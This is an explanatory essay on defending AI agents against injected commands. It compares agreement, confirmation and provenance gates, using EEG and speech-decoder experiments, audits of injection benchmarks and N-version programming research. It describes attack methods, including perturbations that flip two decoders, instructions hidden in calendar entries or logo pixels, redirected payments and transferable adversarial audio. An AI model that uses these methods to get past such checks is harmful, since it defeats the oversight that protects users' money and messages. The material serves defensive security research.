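# Confirmation gates and second-decoder checks against injected commands in AI agents

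## What a gate before execution checks

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run functions such as moving a cursor, sending a message or making a payment. The agent runs a function by issuing a tool call, a structured request that names the function and its arguments. Its instructions may come as typed text, speech or neural activity that a brain-computer interface records and translates. An attacker can insert a command into any of these inputs. By the time this injected command reaches the tools, it may look like one from the user.

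A gate is a check between a command and its execution. One design runs a second decoder and executes the command only if the two outputs match. Another waits for separate approval from the user or an independent signal. Both act at the last point where the command is easy to stop, since a payment or message may be impossible to take back once sent.

### From an input to an effect

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents usually work. The agent receives natural language, the model turns it into a plan of actions, and tools carry out the plan. Speech and brain signals need a decoding step first. A decoder is any component that turns an input into a command the agent can act on, such as a speech recogniser, a neural network that reads electrode data or, for typed text, the language model itself.

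Tai (2026), in *Brain-Prompt Injection*, a June 2026 preprint on brain-computer interfaces that drive an agent, gives a notation for the whole chain. In slightly simplified form:

*y* = *f*(φ(*x*)), and then *a* = *A*(*y*, *m*)

Here *x* is a short window of brain recording, φ turns it into features, *f* is the decoder and *y* is the decoded command. The agent *A* picks an action *a* based on *y* and the context *m*, which is everything the model reads while it works, such as web pages, e-mails and calendar entries. The software then executes *a*, which produces the effect.

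An attacker can alter the agent's action by changing *x* or *m*. Changing *x* makes the decoder output the wrong command, which the agent then carries out faithfully. Changing *m* leaves the decoder's output correct, but the agent departs from it because some web page contained an instruction. Security researchers call the second route prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection, where hostile text in a form field becomes part of a database command. A monitor that reads only the brain signal cannot detect prompt injection, because the signal has not changed.

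Neuralink, the implant company, has connected its device to the AI agent Grok, so the full chain from brain to agent exists as a prototype. According to a Russian-language news item, *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that takes away movement and speech) mentally says "Hey, Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok takes control of the operating system to do it. Neuralink also reported an early typing speed of 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors for one trial participant. If the error rate is per word and errors are independent, a ten-word instruction has about a 45% chance of containing at least one error. A gate therefore needs to catch ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

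The same prototype replaced the physical button that marked the start and end of decoding with software that infers from brain activity when the user wants to speak. This is a real gain for someone who is losing muscle control, but it also removes a signal that did not come from the implant. This work is early. The Polish technology site Chip.pl reports in *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) that one participant has tested the new functions, and that Neuralink has published no detailed data on how accurately the system recognises commands or how reliable the link to Grok is.

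Implanted decoders can be very accurate. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that figure for one patient over two years of independent daily use. The underlying study, listed in NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, covers cursor control as well as speech. But accuracy describes how well a decoder performs on untampered signals, so it does not measure resistance to attack.

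As the range of possible commands grows, decoding also gradually becomes interpretation. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes a move from recognising preset commands to interpreting open-ended mental states. In its example, a language model might interpret a neural pattern associated with frustration as a need for help, a wish to change tasks or physical discomfort, depending on earlier interactions. Such a system records a neural signal and can only infer what the person meant by it.

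### What each gate reads

An agreement gate executes a command only if two decoders produce the same one. It compares only their outputs, which may match because the user intended the command, because both decoders made the same mistake, or because an attacker caused both to produce it.

A confirmation gate executes a command only after a separate approval from the user or an independent signal, such as a click, a spoken yes, or a second brain recording. Any protection it gives comes from this separation, because an attacker who controls the first input does not automatically control the second. The approval is still only evidence of what the user intends, and it can be unreliable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

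A provenance check blocks actions whose instruction comes from an untrusted source, so the system must track each instruction's origin all the way to the tool call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a strict version of the underlying principle, in which untrusted input must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in. One of their examples shows what a looser version allows. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, and the assistant fixes two tool calls in advance, one to read the calendar and one to e-mail a named address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still rewrite the body of the e-mail, so an action with a trusted origin can carry untrusted content.

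| Gate | What it reads | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement gate | The outputs of two decoders | A command the user meant, and one that both decoders got wrong |
| Confirmation gate | An approval from a separate source | A considered approval, and a careless or forged one |
| Provenance check | The recorded origin of the instruction | A genuine signal, and an altered one on the same trusted channel |

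### Tai's experiment

Tai's preprint is a convenient running example because Tai applies all three gates to one small pipeline. The data come from EEGMMI, a public collection of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings made with electrodes on the scalp. Tai used 5,400 events from 60 subjects. In each event, a person closed the left or right fist or imagined doing so. Each event has 16 channels with 512 samples each, so a decoder receives 8,192 numbers and outputs "left" or "right".

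The two decoders are small neural networks from one family, with different filter widths, channel counts, pooling and dropout. Tai trained them ten times from different random seeds. Their average accuracy on clean events was 77.9% and 78.8%, compared with about 50% for guessing, and they disagreed on 17.4% of events. They are much weaker than the UC Davis implant's decoder, and their task is much simpler. The main test has only two tools, cursor-left and cursor-right, and both are stubs that only record the call.

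The confirmation gate has two versions. One looks up the event's true label in the dataset. No real system could do that, and Tai presents it as an upper bound. In the other, a third network decodes a separate EEG window and must produce the same command with a score above a threshold.

Several limits apply to every number from this experiment. The preprint has one author. Everything ran offline on existing recordings, and the attacks change values in a stored array, so nobody has shown that an attacker could produce the same changes through electrodes or hardware. No person gave or withheld consent, since the "approval" is a label or another stretch of EEG. Tai acknowledges the offline setting and the lack of a physical attack or human consent, and describes the work as an audit of what a system must log before anyone can call it safe.

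### One command, with and without gates

Suppose a subject imagines closing the left fist. With no gate, the first decoder outputs "left", the agent issues the cursor-left call, and the stub records it. When the decoder is wrong, as it is on about 22 events in 100, the pipeline records a move to the right instead. An attacker who wants "right" can add a small disturbance to the 8,192 numbers until the decoder's output flips, or leave the signal unchanged and place a written request for "right" in the agent's context.

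With an agreement gate, a second decoder receives the same window, and the command runs only if it also outputs "left"; otherwise the system asks for confirmation or does nothing. This stops an attack that flips only the first decoder, but not one that flips both, and Tai found disturbances that flipped both in every case of the main test. The gate also doesn't stop the injected text, because both decoders correctly output "left" and the agent then calls cursor-right. Comparing the tool call with the agreed command would expose the mismatch here, where the tools are two arrows. It would be much harder with a command like "answer my mail", which dozens of different calls could count as carrying out.

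Even without an attacker, two decoders can agree on a command the user didn't intend, and Tai's averages are enough to estimate how often. With two possible commands, exactly one decoder is right whenever they disagree. The two accuracies add up to 1.567 correct outputs per event. Disagreements account for 0.174 of these. The other 1.393 come in pairs, from events where both decoders are right, so those make up about 0.70 of all events. In the remaining 0.13, both decoders output the same wrong direction. So roughly 16% of the commands that pass the agreement gate go the wrong way on clean data, compared with 22% for a single decoder.

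With the confirmation gate, the altered window still decodes as "right", but the system needs a second window that also decodes as "right", and the subject's second window comes from a "left" event. The attack succeeds only if the third network misreads that window as "right" with a high enough score, or if the attacker can alter it too. In the latter case, Tai's gate let through nearly everything. The gate hinders injected text in the same way, provided that the subject is approving the tool call itself. Approving the decoded command would not help, because that command was "left", which was correct.

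The provenance check has the opposite strengths. It blocks the injected text, because the request for "right" came from an untrusted source, but passes the altered brain signal, which arrives through the system's most trusted channel. In Tai's test, the text attack succeeded at a rate of 1.000 without the check and 0.000 with it. These figures deserve little weight because, in the fixed-text version that Tai describes, the experimenter has already labelled each text as trusted or untrusted, and the router follows any untrusted text that requests the target command unless the check is on. The result shows that the gate needs to know the source of a request, but the test doesn't measure how well a deployed agent could establish that source for a forwarded e-mail or a shared document. Tai also ran a version with the language model Claude Opus 4.7 as the router, under a fixed prompt policy and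 with the same labels supplied, and got the same two figures.

### Two rates that belong together

The residual success rate is the share of attacks that end in an executed unauthorised action with the defence in place. The clean acceptance rate is the share of the user's own commands that the gate lets through when there is no attack. Either rate is easy to perfect if the other is ignored. A gate that refuses every command has a residual success rate of zero but makes the agent unusable. Clean acceptance reaches 1 if the gate is removed, but attacks then succeed as often as they did without the defence.

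A useful baseline between these extremes is a gate that ignores its inputs and accepts a random fraction *q* of all commands. If attacks succeed at rate *s* without a gate, they succeed at rate *q* × *s* with this one, and its clean acceptance rate is *q*. At *q* = 0.5 it halves the number of successful attacks but also blocks half of all clean commands, so reporting only the drop in attacks would make it look effective. A real gate should get credit only for how much further it reduces attacks than this random gate does at the same clean acceptance rate.

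Tai's agreement gate is probably not an effective defence against injected text. In a side test with 20 hostile and 20 harmless context texts, requiring agreement lowered the success rate of the hostile texts from 1.000 to 0.817. The gate does not take the texts as input, so it cannot have detected the attacks. The drop of 0.183 equals the average rate at which a pair of Tai's decoders disagreed on clean events under the same data split. The gate most likely blocked commands whenever the decoders disagreed, regardless of whether there was an attack. The provenance check reduced the success rate of the same attacks to 0.000 and blocked none of the harmless cases.

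Tai reports a clean acceptance rate of 0.806 when left/right commands must pass both the agreement and provenance checks. The strictest setting of the EEG confirmation gate accepted none of 800 unauthorised commands, but it accepted only 6% of the user's own, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 15%). At 6%, if attempts were independent, a user would need about 17 on average to get one command accepted. That might be tolerable for a rare and irreversible action, but it is too many for steering a cursor. When testing hardened decoder pairs, Tai sets their thresholds so that each blocks about 12% of clean commands towards the target, which prevents a pair from looking safer only because it blocks more commands.

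Clean acceptance counts commands as the decoder rendered them, so the 0.806 includes cases in which both decoders were wrong and the cursor call went the wrong way. Conversely, the rate of blocked commands can include correct refusals. In the side test, the confirmation gate that looks up the true label blocked the target command in 0.122 of the harmless cases, compared with 0.107 for agreement. Because that gate checks against the right answer, most of those refusals were probably decoding errors that the user would have wanted blocked.

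## Defining the attack and recording enough to judge a gate

To calculate a residual success rate, the tester has to decide which attacks to count in the denominator and which actions to count as unauthorised in the numerator. The numerator also depends on whether the system kept enough records to recognise an unauthorised action. Mistakes in any of these can change the measured rate more than the gate does.

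### Three attacks, by what the attacker changes

Tai sorts attacks by the variable that the attacker alters:

- In a single-decoder attack, the attacker changes the signal so that the first decoder outputs the attacker's command, and makes no attempt to control the second.
- In a text-only injection, the attacker leaves the signal alone and changes only the context that the agent reads.
- In a shared-input attack, the attacker changes a signal that both decoders read, and tunes the change against both at once.

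Tai's shared-input attacker knows both decoders completely. This is a standard assumption in robustness tests, but someone attacking a real device would probably know less. Tai also lists a fourth class, repeated queries to learn how a decoder behaves, but only as something a system should log.

Attacks on speech systems divide the same way. An attacker might alter a recording to fool one speech recogniser, leave the recording alone and plant a request on a web page, or alter the recording to fool two recognisers at once. As the left/right example showed, an agreement gate helps mainly against the first attack, which targets a single decoder.

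Text-only injection needs a further distinction, because agents are supposed to act on some outside text. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, bases this distinction on who owns the text and what that owner may decide. A company may set the amount on its own bill, so an agent that pays more after the company edits the bill has not fallen for an injection, but an agent that pays more because of an unrelated e-mail has. Likewise, job candidates may describe their skills in a résumé, but may not use it to instruct the recruiter's agent to hire them. A gate that checks only the payment amount cannot distinguish the two billing cases, because the tool call is identical in both.

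Wang and colleagues also distinguish attacks that redirect an action the user wanted from attacks that add a new one. In their example, a user asks an agent to collect shares of a dinner bill from friends. A redirecting attack makes the agent request $300 from one friend instead of $31, and an adding attack makes it send the user's payment password to someone. Redirecting attacks succeeded more often in their tests on AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps. They are also harder to score because the agent calls the right tool and only an argument is wrong.

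### Why a signal monitor misses injected text

Tai gives a short proof that a monitor of the signal alone cannot detect injected text. Let *V*(*x*) be everything the monitor takes from the recording *x*, including, if it uses them, both decoders' outputs and confidence scores. Let *R* be the monitor, which outputs 1 to raise an alarm. The attacker changes the context *m* and leaves *x* as it was, so *V*(*x*) has the same distribution with and without the attack. The monitor's output must then have the same distribution too:

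P[*R*(*V*(*x*)) = 1 | text-only injection] − P[*R*(*V*(*x*)) = 1 | no attack] = 0

A monitor that makes random choices does no better if its randomness is independent of the attack. The agent's action can still change, because it also depends on *m*. More accurate decoders don't help, because the argument doesn't depend on accuracy. The proof doesn't rule out a monitor that reads something besides the signal, such as the tool call or the source of the text.

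Tai's side test with hostile and harmless texts fits this. Alongside the two gates already discussed, it tried a confidence threshold:

| Rule before execution | Rate at which hostile texts got their action | Rate of blocking in harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| First decoder alone | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Confidence threshold of 0.80 | 0.834 | 0.088 |
| Agreement of two decoders | 0.817 | 0.107 |
| Provenance check | 0.000 | 0.000 |

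The confidence threshold probably works like the random gate described earlier, blocking harmless and hostile commands at about the same rate, although it looks slightly useful. The harmless column counts only blocked commands towards the attacker's target. In a related test on the same data split, the first decoder alone sent about half of clean cases to that target. If that share also holds here, the threshold blocked roughly 18% of the harmless commands it could have blocked and 17% of the hostile ones.

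Because Tai fixed the routing rule in advance, the table shows what each gate can observe, not how often real agents follow instructions in hostile text. For comparison, Wang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 44% to 50% against undefended agents on three benchmarks, using payloads that an attacking language model revised for up to 12 rounds.

When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced the fixed rule, its choices matched the rule's in 97.5% of episodes. But the model received the same source labels as the rule, so this shows only that it could follow a labelled policy.

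Tai reports 144,000 episodes for this run but only 480 live calls to the model, or 300 episodes per call. The episode count is the product of 10 training runs, 80 cases, 30 contexts and six policies. Tai therefore uses the episodes to check coverage and bases the statistics on the training runs. A confidence interval computed as if the 144,000 episodes were independent trials would be far too narrow.

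### What the log must contain

Suppose both decoders correctly output "answer my mail", and the agent sends a message to an outside address. In one case the address came from the user's contact list, and in the other it came from an instruction in a hostile e-mail. If the log records the decoders' outputs and the message but omits the source of the instruction, the two entries are identical. Any safety rule based only on this log must then give both cases the same verdict, so it either certifies a successful attack or fails to certify a safe action.

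Tai's logging theorem applies this argument to each log field. For text-only injection, a log needs both the source of the instruction and the executed action, because without the action a blocked injection looks the same as a successful one. For the shared-input attack, Tai adds the second decoder's output under attack, the policy in force and the confirmation status. The table lists all the fields in plain terms.

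| What to record | What stays unclear without it |
|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | Whether the user or a hostile text caused the action |
| Both decoders' outputs, clean and under attack | Whether the second decoder resisted the attack |
| Policy in force | Whether agreement was enough to execute |
| Confirmation status, score and threshold | Whether a separate approval allowed the command, and how narrowly |
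| Tool call, and whether it ran | Whether the attack had an effect |
| User's true command, case, context and training run | Whether the action was unauthorised, and how many separate cases support the rate |

Tai claims that all the listed safety fields are necessary, which seems too strong for the shared-input attack. A log of the user's true command, the attacker's target and the action that ran is enough to tell whether the agent carried out the attacker's command, even without the second decoder's output.

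The remaining fields are needed to explain the outcome. If 100 shared-input attacks end in no unauthorised action, the second decoder may have resisted all of them, or it may have failed every time and a missing confirmation stopped each command. The residual success rate is zero either way, but in the second case the agreement gate contributed nothing, and removing the confirmation step would let every attack through.

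The true command is the hardest field to fill in, because a deployed system has only the decoders' estimates of it. It is therefore easier to check from live logs whether a gate followed its policy than whether it carried out the user's intention.

The user's true command also determines which cases to count when calculating the rate of unauthorised actions. An attacker who wants "right" achieves nothing unauthorised if the user wanted "right" too. Tai's routing test has 120 attack cases per training run, but the user's command differs from the attacker's target in only 60 of them, so Tai divides by 60. If a gate let through 30 of those 60, the rate would be 50%, whereas dividing by all 120 would give 25%.

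### How scoring distorts the result

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, September 2026 preprint) audits one prompt-injection benchmark and its harness, the software that runs an agent through test scenarios and scores it. The harness counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used one of the tools the attacker wanted, whatever the arguments. But the user's own task often required the same tool. An agent could query a database because the user had asked it to, ignore a hidden instruction to steal bank details, and still count as compromised.

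Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. 56 attacks (21.7%) succeeded when scored by tool name, and 3 (1.2%) when scored by argument, which requires the call to match what the attacker wanted. The agents' behaviour was the same in both counts, so the whole difference is scoring error. The runs pool two models, with and without defences. One attack in 43 succeeded against the stronger model with no defence.

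Another defect kept most attacks from reaching the agent. The harness inserted the hostile text only if a free-text field in the scenario matched one of four fixed strings. The field did not match in 39 of 43 attack scenarios (91%), but the harness still ran them and counted them as attack trials. By itself, this defect makes any defence look better, because the denominator includes attacks that cannot succeed.

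Together, the two defects produced a false alarm about Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its reported attack success rate was 62.8%, but under Shaw's corrected harness, none of 43 attacks succeeded. The model opened the content containing the payload in 41 of them, so failure to reach the attack does not explain the result. This comparison is less direct than the rescoring of the 258 runs, because Shaw had to run new tests with the missing payloads in place.

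The harness also distorted the results on legitimate tasks. It gave all scenarios the same small set of files and e-mails, so some legitimate tasks failed because a file did not exist, and it attributed those failures to the defence. Even an agent with no defence appeared to reject legitimate tasks. In Shaw's recorded runs, separating out such failures lowered the false-rejection rate from 10.3% to 6.7%. An error like this would make a gate's clean acceptance rate look lower than it is.

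Other benchmarks have problems similar to those Shaw found. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, examined Agent Security Bench. This benchmark added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let an undefended GPT-4o agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. In AgentDojo, another widely used benchmark, they found attack text that overwrote the bill the user wanted to pay, so no agent could complete that task, even if it resisted the attack.

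According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), four of five benchmarks judge success mainly by exact yes-or-no matches on function calls or the state of the environment. Fixed conditions like these can work, and Shaw's corrected scorer also uses them, but they have to cover the function arguments, especially for attacks that redirect a payment the user requested.

Evaluating a gate that acts just before execution also requires deciding when an attack counts as successful. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful once the agent requests the malicious tool call with the required arguments, whether or not the call runs. That definition suits a test of whether the agent was fooled, but it could count a blocked attack as a success if applied unchanged to a gate that stops calls after the agent requests them. Shaw scores executed calls and also records blocked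 ones, which distinguishes an attack that the gate stopped from one that the agent never attempted.

A low attack success rate can also mislead. Shaw used payloads fixed in advance and warns against reading the 0% for Llama as evidence of safety. Wang and colleagues report a 0% attack success rate on a command-line benchmark for CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted data away from the agent's plan. But the agent also scored 0% on the benchmark's ordinary tasks, compared with 82.2% without the defence, and they note that problems with delivering payloads affected CaMeL's results. We can therefore infer almost nothing about CaMeL's security from its 0% attack success rate.

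Shaw's harness checks for such errors before a test starts. It does not run a scenario if the place for the payload does not exist, if the user's task would never lead the agent to read it, or if the attacker's success condition could never be met. It then saves every tool call with its arguments and result, each decision by a defence, and the success condition, so another researcher can rescore the runs without access to the model.

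### When the source label is wrong

Outside a test like Tai's, a system has to produce its own source labels. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) shows how an attacker can exploit a gap in them. The attacker hides an instruction in the pixels or metadata of a logo in an e-mail signature. A text scanner finds nothing because there is no text yet. Later, one of the agent's tools extracts the hidden content, and the instruction enters the agent's context as ordinary tool output. The extraction tool then acts as a decoder in the path to execution, even if its developer thought of it as an image utility.

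Their defence is a policy monitor, fixed code outside the model that allows or blocks tool calls according to written rules. It has a list of tools that extract concealed or encoded content, including text recognition for images. The monitor labels the output of these tools, and anything derived from it, as untrusted. Once untrusted output enters a session, the monitor blocks critical calls, such as exporting secrets or sending e-mail. It keeps its own record of sources, so a compromised agent cannot evade the check by presenting a valid label from harmless data.

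The undefended system leaked secrets on all 24 hidden payloads. A keyword scanner and a pattern matcher each missed 15, while the monitor stopped all 24. A simpler tracker without cryptographic signatures did equally well as long as everything stayed within one trusted system, so labelling at the moment of extraction explains the monitor's result in this test. The signatures matter when an untrusted agent passes a label to a different system.

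Yocam and colleagues then removed a decoder from the list. The monitor labelled the decoder's output as trusted, and the attack succeeded. No signature failed, and the monitor followed its rule, which treats an unlisted tool's output as trusted unless one of the tool's inputs is already untrusted. When they put a harmless tool on the list, the monitor blocked a legitimate call. They demonstrated both failures in a small testbed, so the results can't be used to estimate how often either would occur in practice.

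One repair would be for the tool that fetches outside e-mail to label everything it returns as untrusted. Under the inheritance rule, the label would pass to the logo and then to the output of any extraction tool, listed or not. But reading a single outside e-mail would then block critical calls for the rest of the session. Yocam and colleagues handle a smaller version of this problem with a logged approval that clears one specific value. In their example, the user wants to pay an invoice whose number comes from a scanned image. Two of three legitimate tasks finished without the approval, and all three finished with it. The security of that payment then depends on whoever gives the approval.

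Other provenance systems also rely on lists. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests its tracking against a catalogue of tools that can bring in hostile data and tools that can cause harm with it. Its benchmark measures whether attacker-controlled content reached or influenced a listed tool, not whether an unauthorised action followed, so its scores are not residual success rates. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats a value as hostile if the system cannot resolve its recorded source. That rule alone would not catch the unlisted decoder, because the system correctly records which tool produced the text and its only error is trusting that tool.

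*AGATE* (2026) instead compares the contents of a proposed action with stored text from earlier sources. It checks both the raw text and the decoded forms it recognises, which could reveal some hidden instructions after extraction, but not those in an encoding it doesn't know. Storage is also limited, so old entries eventually drop out. *AGATE* records when a session exceeds its storage budget. An auditor needs this record because a check may have found no match only because the matching text had already been dropped.

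## Adding a second decoder that reads the same input

An agreement gate only helps when the second decoder does not repeat the first one's mistake. The usual argument is that separately built decoders have different flaws. Engineers began making the same argument about ordinary software in the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and compares the outputs. With three or more versions, the system can follow the majority, but with two it can only detect a disagreement and fall back to a safe default.

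Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) traces the proposal to a 1977 paper by Avizienis and Chen. Two-version systems that work like an agreement gate soon went into service. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe one on the Airbus A310, where two programs control the wing slats and flaps and the system disconnects if their outputs stay too far apart. Another, on Swedish railways around Gothenburg, turns the signals red when its two programs disagree.

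Adding a second version is appealing because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. But versions built by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently.

### Testing whether versions fail independently

Knight and Leveson ran the first large experiment designed to test that claim. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be included. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a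 reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 inputs on which two or more programs failed. Two or more failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much worse than this average. In a million tests, one Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have shared none, but the Irvine program failed every time the Virginia program did. An agreement gate could still have caught some of these shared failures, because Knight and Leveson recorded a failure whenever any of the 241 results was wrong, and two programs can be wrong in different ways.

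One shared mistake shows how this can happen without copying. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and all 37 were on inputs where the first version also failed.

The result was controversial, and Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Bishop, one dispute was over whether students could stand in for professional developers. Bishop also suggests that the missile task might be close to a worst case because its specification combines many conditions with OR. An error in one condition often has no visible effect until the input makes the other conditions false, so errors in different versions tend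 to show up on the same inputs.

Later experiments also found dependence, to varying degrees. In a NASA experiment with 20 versions, a majority vote of three still failed about a quarter as often as a single version. In a flight-control experiment with better programs and fewer shared faults, the average improvement was about 13 times. Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result, which came from one application with programs of at most 1,004 lines. They concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

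### Why hard inputs defeat independence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave the standard explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. The model's central quantity is θ(*x*), which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* defines as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

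P(both fail) = E[θ(*X*)²] = (E[θ(*X*)])² + Var(θ(*X*))

The first term on the right is the probability that the versions fail together if their failures are independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which cannot be negative. So versions from the same process fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and the rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

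Suppose that each version is wrong on 1% of inputs overall. The joint failure rate depends on how those errors are spread:

| Difficulty of the inputs | Each version wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every input has a 1% failure chance | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% of inputs have a 9.1% chance, the rest 0.1% | 1% | 0.083% |
| 2% of inputs have a 50% chance, the rest none | 1% | 0.5% |

In the last row, both versions fail on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 of all inputs, which is 50 times what independence predicts. When the first version is wrong, the second is also wrong half the time, even though it is right on 99% of inputs overall. Testing each version separately gives the same 1% failure rate in all three rows. To tell the rows apart, a tester has to run both versions on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

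For a long time θ(*x*) was only a theoretical quantity. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen later measured it in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, using more than 6,000 programs people had written to one specification. Measuring the rate of joint failures becomes impractical when the target rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that two decoders fail together less than once in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million trials without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

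Both decoders can fail together more often under attack, because the attacker chooses the input. In the last row of the table, an attacker who could recognise the hard inputs would make both versions fail on 25% of attempts instead of 0.5%. An attacker with copies of both decoders could do even better by searching for an input that makes both produce the desired command, as Tai's attacker did against two EEG decoders.

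The same mathematics also suggests how to choose a better pair. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different development methods and so have different difficulty functions, θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>:

P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>(*X*)] × E[θ<sub>B</sub>(*X*)] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>(*X*), θ<sub>B</sub>(*X*))

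A covariance can be negative. If the 2% of inputs that are hard for A are all easy for B, A and B never fail together. Bishop reports that this sometimes happens in practice. In one follow-up experiment on reactor-protection software, a fault in one program always produced a 1 and a fault in the other always produced a 0, so the programs could not both be wrong on the same input.

### Comparing transcripts of the same audio

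Speech recognition is a good test of the idea because many companies have built recognisers for the same task. The attack here is adversarial audio, a recording with small changes that make a recogniser output text of the attacker's choice while a person still hears the original words. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2019), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, built a detector that works as follows:

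1. The target recogniser and one or more auxiliary recognisers each transcribe the same recording.
2. The detector converts every transcript into a code for how its words sound, so that different spellings of a similar sound count as close.
3. It compares the target's code with each auxiliary's and gives each pair a similarity score from 0 to 1.
4. A small classifier reads the scores and decides whether the recording is adversarial.

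The target was DeepSpeech 0.1.0, an open-source recogniser. The auxiliaries were DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. In one attack, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't", but the target output "A sight for sore eyes". Google and Amazon transcribed the real sentence, and the newer DeepSpeech produced "I wish you live". The target's transcript differs so much from the others that the classifier can easily detect the attack.

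The test used 2,400 ordinary clips and 2,400 adversarial ones. One attack method, used for 1,800 clips, required knowledge of the target's internals. The other, used for 600, did not, but it could insert only two words. With all three auxiliaries, the detector classified 99.88% of clips correctly. It raised a false alarm on 0.04% of ordinary clips, or about one, and missed 0.21% of adversarial clips, or about five. Zeng and colleagues also tried using only the newer DeepSpeech and setting a threshold from ordinary clips, without any examples of attacks. They caught all 2,400 attacks, but they also got false alarms on 4.13% of ordinary clips.

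These impressive figures come from favourable conditions, since the ordinary clips were clean speech. When Zeng and colleagues added heavy noise to 118 clips that people could still understand, the detector flagged more than 90% of them. They count this as successful detection of an untargeted attack, but a gate that used this detector in front of a voice-controlled agent could also block most of what a real user says in a loud room.

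The similarity score also creates a problem for commands. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method will probably fail if the attacker's text is close to what the speaker said. "Pay fifteen dollars" and "pay fifty dollars" sound alike, so a score that allows for small differences in sound might miss an attack that replaces one with the other. A gate could instead compare the parsed tool calls and require the amounts to match exactly. That would be safer, but it would block some commands because of harmless transcription differences.

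### When adversarial audio transfers

All 2,400 attacks in this test aimed to fool one recogniser. The detector's accuracy depends on the premise that adversarial audio does not transfer, meaning that a recording made to fool one recogniser will not produce the same text in another. Zeng and colleagues had reasons to believe this in 2019. They took recordings that fooled Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, and altered them again to fool DeepSpeech. The altered recordings fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi. Attacks on Kaldi even failed when the researchers changed a single setting for how Kaldi samples the audio.

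That last result is weaker support for a second decoder than it looks. An attack that fails against a nearly identical copy of its target is fragile, and a better attack might work on both recognisers, since they may still share most of their weaknesses.

Zeng and colleagues anticipated attacks that could fool several recognisers. They had no such audio, so they simulated it by combining similarity scores. For example, to simulate a recording that also fooled Google, they replaced a real attack's low Google score with a high score from an ordinary clip. A detector trained on the real attacks still caught 99.83% of simulated attacks that fooled the target and one auxiliary. When the simulated attacks fooled the target and two of the three auxiliaries, it caught only 30% to 65%, depending on which two.

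Training on these harder cases raised detection to about 98%, since the classifier could learn to raise an alarm when only one transcript differed. False alarms rose from 0.04% to 3.47%. No amount of training would help against a recording that fooled every recogniser, because all the transcripts would match, as they do for an ordinary command.

By 2021, it was no longer generally true that adversarial audio made for one recogniser would fail on another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, made adversarial audio on DeepSpeech that also fooled commercial recognisers, including Microsoft's, without knowing how those systems worked or what data they were trained on. A survey from about the same time had reported that such attempts almost always fail. Chen and colleagues think the earlier recordings failed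 because they carried the target phrase too weakly, not because recognisers are inherently different. Their result shows that transfer is possible, not that it is common. It also concerns recognisers from 2021, so a builder has to test transfer on the pair that will run in the product.

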